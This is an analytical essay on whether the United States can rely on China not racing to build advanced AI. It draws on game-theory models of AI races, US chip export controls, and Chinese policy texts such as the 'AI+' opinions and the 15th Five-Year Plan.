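# Can a leading power rely on rivals choosing not to race for advanced AI?

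## What racing means and why a rival's intentions matter

The race argument in AI policy holds that a country must develop advanced artificial intelligence quickly because a rival will do so anyway. Usually the country is the United States and the rival is China. In September the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set down the version he often hears in conversations about AI safety:

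1. The United States has to slow AI development, or it may build a machine that people cannot control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

The view that the United States ought to slow down is a judgement about danger, and the view that it cannot do so alone is a judgement about strategy. The claim that China will not slow down is a factual one about another state, and people often treat it as given instead of checking it against evidence. Thompson describes many conversations in which well-informed people in the AI industry admitted that they were not experts on China, then defended American strategy based on what they said China would do.

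The claim is also ambiguous. China might press ahead whatever the United States does, in which case the conclusion follows. Or it might press ahead because the United States does, in which case an American slowdown, or a deal for both to slow, could change the fact the argument rests on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, lean towards the second possibility. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but may feel compelled to race if the view that a race is under way takes hold.

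Recent diplomacy does not settle the matter. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At talks in Shenzhen two months later, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but they are still some evidence against treating Chinese refusal to cooperate as common knowledge.

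### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition more exact than that. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings in the US Congress, quotes two quite different company definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in 2018 of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google's definition is based on imitating the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard. A laboratory can therefore be pursuing AGI by one definition and something more modest by another. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is even more ambiguous because it can also mean "general-purpose AI".

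Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some developers now treat AGI as a step toward it. One feared route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same.

The word "superintelligence" has recently become ambiguous in American official usage. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump issued an order in September 2026 telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), for example, uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean the chips that run today's AI. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Xi had also agreed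 to the new term. The term's appearance in a government text from late 2026 is therefore not evidence that the government is trying to build a superhuman machine.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run them, supplied mainly by specialised chips. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through an economy, into factories, hospitals and phones, rather than the building of more capable AI.

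Racing means speeding up work on the most capable AI to get there before a rival, and accepting extra cost or risk to do so. A country that spends heavily on AI for its factories is competing hard, but over diffusion, meaning how widely AI is used, rather than over the most capable AI. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes Chinese developers as pursuing different goals from American developers: efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

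A company can also work on frontier AI without trying to be first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on the hard problems of safety and security. A fast follower is not racing by the definition above, but it can still worry a leader that is thinking of slowing down, because the follower will close the gap if it keeps its pace.

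### Where the two countries stand

In early December 2026, the strongest publicly available models were American, and the best open-weight models were Chinese. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained numerical values, so anyone can download and run it.) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the two groups on a common index. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached about three months before.

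The figure depends on what one measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that American and British government testers put an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Such comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. A lag of any length does not show whether a country is racing and losing or is content to follow.

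American policy partly explains the lag. The United States uses export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence to ship certain goods to certain places, to ban sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, has widened them at irregular intervals since October 2022 to cover more chips and the equipment for making them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). For years the controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China.

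A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close that gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. More sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The White House has also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies but don't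 cut them off from it.

### The state, its means and its companies

"China is racing" may mean that China's leaders want to build the most capable AI first, that the country has the chips, money and people to try, or that Chinese companies are trying, whether or not the leadership shares their aim. People often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is weaker evidence for the others.

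In China, the state and leading AI companies differ in their aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI, judging by a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Moonshot also gives AGI as its goal. Thompson, who reports both, finds that American experts are becoming less confident that China is not seriously pursuing AGI. Yet Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told him that Xi sees AI as enabling a huge range of industries, and that the country's biggest AI policy of recent years, "AI+", is a plan for applying AI to manufacturing, science and the rest of the economy. Liang's remarks to investors are therefore good evidence about DeepSeek but poor evidence about the Politburo.

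The United States has the same gap. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the country might reassure its rivals, observes that American companies, rather than the government, seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. Foreign observers may not make this distinction. The paper cites evidence that some treat private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's, and the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI make it easier to see them that way. Chinese analysts who infer Washington's intentions from Silicon Valley's spending would be making the same mistake as Americans who infer Beijing's intentions from DeepSeek.

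Chinese companies alone, however, might be enough to support the race argument. If they are racing and the state lets them, China will not slow down, whatever Xi wants. The leadership's wishes would still matter, because it could hold the companies back if it were willing to, even if that set back its other goals. We can't infer whether it would be willing from officials' lack of enthusiasm for AGI.

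### Choice and constraint

A state that is not racing may have decided against it, or it may want to race but be unable to, and the two can look alike from outside. Chinese laboratories, for example, work hard to get more out of fewer chips. Brookings attributes this partly to necessity, because export controls and smaller budgets prevent them from matching American companies on compute, and partly to government policy, which steers the industry towards adoption. Either cause alone would produce the same behaviour.

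A rival's leaders can quickly reverse a choice not to race, but if a constraint is holding them back, they have to overcome it first. To remove a shortage of chips, for example, China would have to build factories, find smugglers or persuade Washington to sell, and each of these takes time or someone else's consent.

Both kinds of limit have applied to the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation made by the American company Nvidia. In 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China, but Beijing then restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences granted case by case. Most of the chips that each firm could buy under its American licence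 had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

Beijing limited H200 imports by choice and loosened the limit within months, once it began to hurt. The American ban on the most advanced chips stayed in place throughout, and Beijing had no power to lift it. Beijing kept foreign chips out to build up a domestic industry, not out of caution about powerful AI. A state that planned to race in five years' time, on its own hardware, might do the same.

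Constraints also have weaknesses. They provide little evidence of what the state would do without them, and the leading power controls some of them. For example, Washington imposed the chip controls and has repeatedly loosened them. Rendall and colleagues interpret the loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved like a racer either.

### Relying and expecting

A leading power may expect restraint from a rival, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not. It needs better evidence to rely on that restraint, because relying on it means acting in a way that would do damage if the expectation proved wrong.

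The more a leader stands to lose if its rival races, the surer it must be of the rival's restraint before slowing down. Let *p* be the probability that the rival races, *G* what the leader gains by slowing down if the rival holds back (chiefly a lower risk of losing control of its own systems), and *L* what the leader loses by slowing down if the rival races. Slowing down is worth it on average only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, *p* must be under 10 percent. An analyst who puts the chance of Chinese racing at 20 percent expects restraint, but would be wrong to rely on it in this case. If the gain and loss are equal, *p* only has to be under 50 percent, so expecting restraint is enough to justify relying on it.

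Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about *L*. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes losing AI to China would be decisive, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this, and says specialists in nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept. Someone who agrees with Bessent will demand near-certainty about Chinese intentions, while someone who agrees with Sheehan can accept much less and may reach a different policy from the same evidence about Beijing.

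The sum treats *p* as fixed, although an American slowdown might itself raise or lower it. It also leaves out how *L* depends on time. *L* is small if the leader would notice a Chinese sprint within weeks and could speed up again before losing its lead. If the leader would find out a year late, *L* could be very large, and a bet at the same 20 percent would be reckless.

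## What game theory says about holding back

The calculation above assumed that a leader gains something by slowing down if its rival holds back. But a leader might prefer to race even against a rival it knows is holding back, because it would win more easily. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes these two situations. Good evidence of a rival's restraint should change the leader's decision only in the first.

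### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose a leader and a rival each decide whether to race or hold back without seeing the other's decision. The leader values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The value of racing alone is not yet specified.

If racing alone is worth 5, the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
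|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Leader races** | 5 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back (1 − *p* in the earlier sum). On average, holding back is worth 4 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*), or 4*q*. Racing is worth 5 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. Racing is better by 1 whatever *q* is, so evidence about what the rival will do doesn't change the better choice. If the rival has the same payoffs, both race and each gets 1, though each would have got 4 if both had held back.

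If racing alone is worth only 3, the leader is in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Leader races** | 3 | 1 |

Holding back is still worth 4*q*, but racing is now worth 3 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1. Holding back is better when 4*q* is greater than 2*q* + 1, so *q* must be above one half. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. These are known as Nash equilibria because neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

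People often present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this framing in order to dispute it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race whatever China did, so the claim that China will not slow down is unnecessary. Someone who says that America would slow down if China did is describing an assurance game, and needs evidence about what China will do.

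### Cutting corners to win

Countries can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing disaster.

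Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and *s* is the safety level all the teams have chosen. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level. Safety rises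 with *µ*, because cutting precautions brings less advantage when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With *µ* set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No one's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
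| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about capabilities, although with five teams, moving from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's adds less than one percentage point. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster.

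There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both *µ* and enmity are low. When *µ* is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to win.

Every team in the model is already trying to be first, and the information in it concerns how capable the rivals are. The result therefore isn't an argument against finding out whether a rival means to race. It applies more directly to estimates of how far China lags. An American government would have a reason to take fewer precautions if it learned that China was close behind, and could take more if it learned that China was far behind.

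### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examined which game two countries developing AGI would be playing. In their model, each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

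A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, and a country does better at the baseline pace when the probability that its rival also keeps to that pace is greater than the gain divided by *c*.

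If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other. If *c* is 24, each should keep to the baseline pace when it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If *c* is 48, that threshold falls to 25 percent. Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, as the title suggests, therefore depends on how large the two governments think the shared danger is.

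In both games, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration is enough to expose both to the full danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer could add to the danger. In that case, the leader might do better to hold back even if its rival were racing.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found that a leader pauses while the country behind it races if the leader is far enough ahead and sufficiently afraid of catastrophe. They assume that a pause is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Raising the value of holding back alone from 0 to 2 in the assurance table above has a similar effect. Holding back is then better for the leader in both columns, so it does not need to rely on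 the rival. But Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium on superintelligence are limited at present, and their model tends to produce a race when two countries are almost level.

Governments can also revise their choices. Abraham and colleagues modelled a series of rounds in which AGI might arrive at any time and AI brings smaller returns until it does. In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Suppose accelerating alone brings a net gain of 9 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, mutual restraint lasts only if the baseline pace earns at least 1 more than accelerating in each round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 9 more. In another version, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. The threat works best when AGI is likely to be many rounds away, and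 it works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

A government that believes AGI is near therefore has less reason to hold back, even if its aims have not changed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, suggests that catastrophic risks that build up over time could instead create conditions for cooperation.

### The Manhattan trap

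In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that under these assumptions a race is too dangerous to be worth winning, for three reasons.

A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the leader can build superintelligence. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing either. It might not attack if the project were secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. It might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

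Second, a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Third, even a controlled system would give enormous power to the few people who ran it, and could end democracy in the country that won.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes this an assurance game. Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. If *q* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is better when 10*q* is greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one ninth. Because that threshold is so low, an agreement might hold even if inspectors missed a lot.

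But the low threshold comes from the illustrative value of 10 for mutual restraint. Elsewhere, Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours racing. An American government close to building superintelligence sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not, which the government considers as disastrous as losing control. If it cares only about national survival, it goes ahead even though it believes China will probably hold back. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. If going ahead also carried a 10 percent risk of war, the two choices would be about equally dangerous. No one can estimate these risks precisely enough to settle a choice that depends on a few percentage points.

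### The security dilemma

So far *q* has not depended on what the leader does, but a rival may react. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem as the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Abraham and colleagues note that the dilemma is particularly bad when others cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI can both strengthen and break cyber defences, and Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI as easily as they count planes or missiles.

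Suppose the rival holds back with probability *h* if the leader holds back and probability *r* if the leader races. In the assurance game above, holding back is now better for the leader when 4*h* is greater than 2*r* + 1. If both probabilities are 45 percent, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.9, so the leader should race. If racing would lower the rival's probability of holding back to 20 percent, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back is still worth 1.8, so the leader should hold back.

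The effect can even make holding back the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma. This happens when 4*h* is greater than 4*r* + 1, or when the leader's restraint raises the probability of the rival's restraint by more than 25 percentage points. Evidence of how the rival would react can therefore help a leader decide in a prisoner's dilemma, although a forecast of the rival's plans cannot.

This requires the rival to see the leader's choice before making its own, and to have a reason to hold back when the leader does. A rival that also valued racing alone at 5 would have no such reason unless it expected further rounds. An American slowdown could even make China more likely to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind may see a careful leader as a chance to overtake. Whether *h* is higher or lower than *r* therefore depends on facts about the rival.

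### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest. They start with the payoffs that the case for racing implies and change them in three steps. The last column below shows how high *q* must be for holding back to be better than racing.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Threshold for *q* |
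|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The second row reflects several separate dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that technical research alone cannot remove them. Laws and agreements take time, and safety tests are of little use to a country unwilling to stop when a system fails them.

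Yet these dangers do not make restraint the better choice in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. This is true in the strict sense, because racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that is certain to hold back, but racing is still better if there is any doubt that the rival will do so. Only the last step produces an assurance game, and it depends mainly on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety rules and checks on compliance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter, not the exact numbers, so the threshold of one third is only an illustration.

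The best objection to holding back is that a rival determined to race creates most of the danger anyway, so the leader would gain little safety and give up its chance of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain to race, and a rival is much less likely to race if the leader does not. The first point is too weak, because a 10 percent chance of restraint is still well below their own threshold. The second point is the security dilemma, and it is only as strong as the evidence that China would be less likely to race if the leader held back.

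A stronger answer, which they mention but do not develop, is that losing control of AI could be much worse than being dominated by a rival. If so, a leader might be right to hold back even while a rival races, provided that a second reckless project would add substantially to the danger.

Another argument for racing is that a large lead would leave time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead this way when the most dangerous stage arrived. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this idea, since the strongest team in it takes more care when it is further ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The argument also works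 only if racing widens the lead. If China speeds up just as much in response, both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner and the United States gains no extra time for safety.

### Payoffs and beliefs

None of these models can show what payoffs real governments face or what they believe. Roussel and colleagues recognise that governments' decisions depend on how dangerous they think AI is, and argue that fear of it is growing. They cite open letters from researchers and company leaders, and a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The letters and the poll are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders fear, or of what they would risk to avoid coming second.

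Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same payoffs and see the same dangers, and list both assumptions as limitations. They also combine the benefits of building AGI with those of diffusion, which may matter more to China. If so, China might lose relatively little by coming second. In the example above, reducing the difference between *A* and *B* from 60 to 15 only for China would cut its gain from accelerating alone from 12 to 3. With a shared cost of 10, China would then be in an assurance game while the United States remained in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would accelerate whatever it expected China to do. China would see this and accelerate too, although it would have held back if the United States had. To an outside observer, both countries would appear to have wanted to race.

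## What Chinese leaders and party documents say about AI

Chinese leaders publish much of what they want from AI in plans, speeches and party journals. The full text of the Chinese government's current five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, opens by stating that its purpose is to set out the state's strategic intentions, make the government's priorities clear and guide what companies and other organisations do. Texts like this are much better evidence of what Chinese leaders ask their officials to do than of what they would risk to avoid coming second to the United States, for which they are weak evidence.

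### The 2017 plan and the 2018 Politburo session

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Its best-known goal is for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a study of Chinese policy documents from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, traces the pursuit of AGI back to this plan. The State Council's research topics included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which in Chinese contains the usual term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But the phrase could just as well mean general-purpose mathematical models for use in AI.

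ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate in early 2025 between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Skeptic points out that in the years after the 2017 plan, Beijing prioritized narrow uses of AI such as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

In October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping described AI as a key lever for winning the initiative in global scientific competition and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. He did not mention AGI, but the Jamestown Foundation calls his speech "a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions". The speech is good evidence that Xi wanted China to make fundamental discoveries, not just apply other people's. It is evidence about AGI only if Xi already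 thought in 2018 that advancing the frontier of AI would lead to AGI, and nothing in the passages Jamestown quotes suggests he did.

### "General" or "general-purpose"

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before.

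The term could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, because *tongyong* describes something with many uses. ChatGPT was already general-purpose in 2023, since it could draft a letter or correct computer code, but it was not AGI. The Politburo may have wanted China to build AGI, which nobody had built, or only to have good chatbots of its own.

ChinaTalk's Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed AI with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic replies that party media usually explain major announcements afterwards. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, referred to the Politburo's statement and explained how *tongyong* AI differs from specialised AI. The writer defined it by its ability to do several kinds of task, not to outthink people, and said it was still in its "early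 stages".

This article is the best available evidence of what the phrase meant in 2023, because officials read *People's Daily* to learn what such phrases are supposed to mean. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology seems to have given the phrase a modest meaning too. It made *tongyong* AI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described were for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips.

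Other Chinese institutions use the term more ambitiously. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries have backed since 2020, tries to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, so "general-purpose AI" would be a misleading translation of its name. But Inner Mongolia and Anhui both hosted competitions in 2023 for new applications of *tongyong* AI, and the more than 300 teams that took part in Anhui's were unlikely to be working on human-level AI. Always translating the term as "AGI" would therefore make Chinese policy look more ambitious than it is, though "general-purpose AI" would sometimes understate its ambition.

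The usual meaning of *tongyong* AI may also be changing. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the field was passing from "weak AI to strong AI", an older term for machines with humanlike general intelligence. In a dialogue in the same newspaper, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), Peng and Zeng (2026) treat *tongyong* AI and superintelligence as separate subjects, and Peng remarks that people discuss the first with enthusiasm. Chinese officials have a separate term for superintelligence, so a call to develop *tongyong* AI is weak evidence of interest in superintelligence, however *tongyong* is translated.

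### The April 2025 study session and "AI+"

Xi spoke about AI again at another Politburo study session in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered close to the frontier. Analysts who disagree about China's aims quote different parts of his remarks. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), quotes the state broadcaster's headline about China maintaining "an application-oriented approach", and Xi's remarks on data, industry and markets. The Jamestown Foundation quotes his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and his demand for progress in basic theory and for hardware and software under China's own control.

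Both sets of quotations are accurate, and Xi evidently wanted all of these things. The session is evidence that he cares about more than applications, but not that he wants AGI in particular. A country that only wanted better factories and hospitals would also want its own chips and better theory.

In August 2025 the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into a programme, *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI+" Action*. ("Opinions" here are instructions to lower levels of government.) According to a blog post by Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese official texts, the programme covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The State Council's target is for more than 70 percent of potential users to have adopted new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than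 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

Local governments, which have to carry out the targets, have since copied them. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the Chongqing municipal government's five-year AI plan for the south-western city, also aims for more than 90 percent adoption by 2030.

All three "AI+" targets concern how widely AI is used, and a country could meet them with models no better than today's. The Jamestown Foundation nevertheless argues that the targets tie AGI to China's plans for modernisation, because it treats agents and large models as "AGI-adjacent". It interprets a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry in a similar way because officials there discussed "general large models", but that is the Chinese name for models such as ChatGPT, as opposed to models for a single industry. The State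 Council did ask for faster work on large models for science, which might eventually speed up AI research too, but it set no date for China to have a model of any particular ability.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), a research firm's note, calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, the "AI+" opinions, issued seven months earlier, did not mention AGI.

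Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) gives an English version of the draft plan, which says the country will encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short commentaries on the plan, Johanna Costigan instead translates the phrase as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and finds nothing closer to a mention of AGI anywhere in the plan. She thinks the Chinese term describes how many uses a tool has, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise its likeness to human intelligence.

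Xinhua's choice of "artificial general intelligence" is some evidence against Costigan's translation, because Xinhua is the state news agency. But the translator may have used the standard English equivalent without meaning to endorse a particular interpretation. It would also be strange for planners to say that China should explore ways towards general-purpose AI, as her translation implies, when several Chinese companies were already selling it by 2026. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to AI more general than any that exists, even if the planners had no exact definition in mind.

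The planners' verb for AGI, "explore", is less ambiguous than their term for AGI itself, and it is weaker than the language they use for AI in general. Martin Chorzempa, also writing for DigiChina, observes that they repeatedly call for China to "accelerate" the development and use of AI. They borrow military language about storming "heavily fortified positions" and want to win the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". They also left AGI out of their list of future industries, which in the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026) includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. That omission is weak evidence that AGI is a low priority, because AI has its own programme elsewhere in the plan.

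Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, from 2021. AI has clearly become much more important to the leadership, but the count doesn't show how much of that interest is in building more capable AI rather than spreading what already exists. Costigan more usefully compares the plan with the government's annual work report, which sets out tasks for the coming year. The work report covers "AI+" and open-source models but does not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing in the longer term but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

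### Two readings of the record

Several analysts conclude that China puts application first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They added that the leadership had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of heavy investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. According to Rinehart, most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature treated AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for a "moonshot" the year before.

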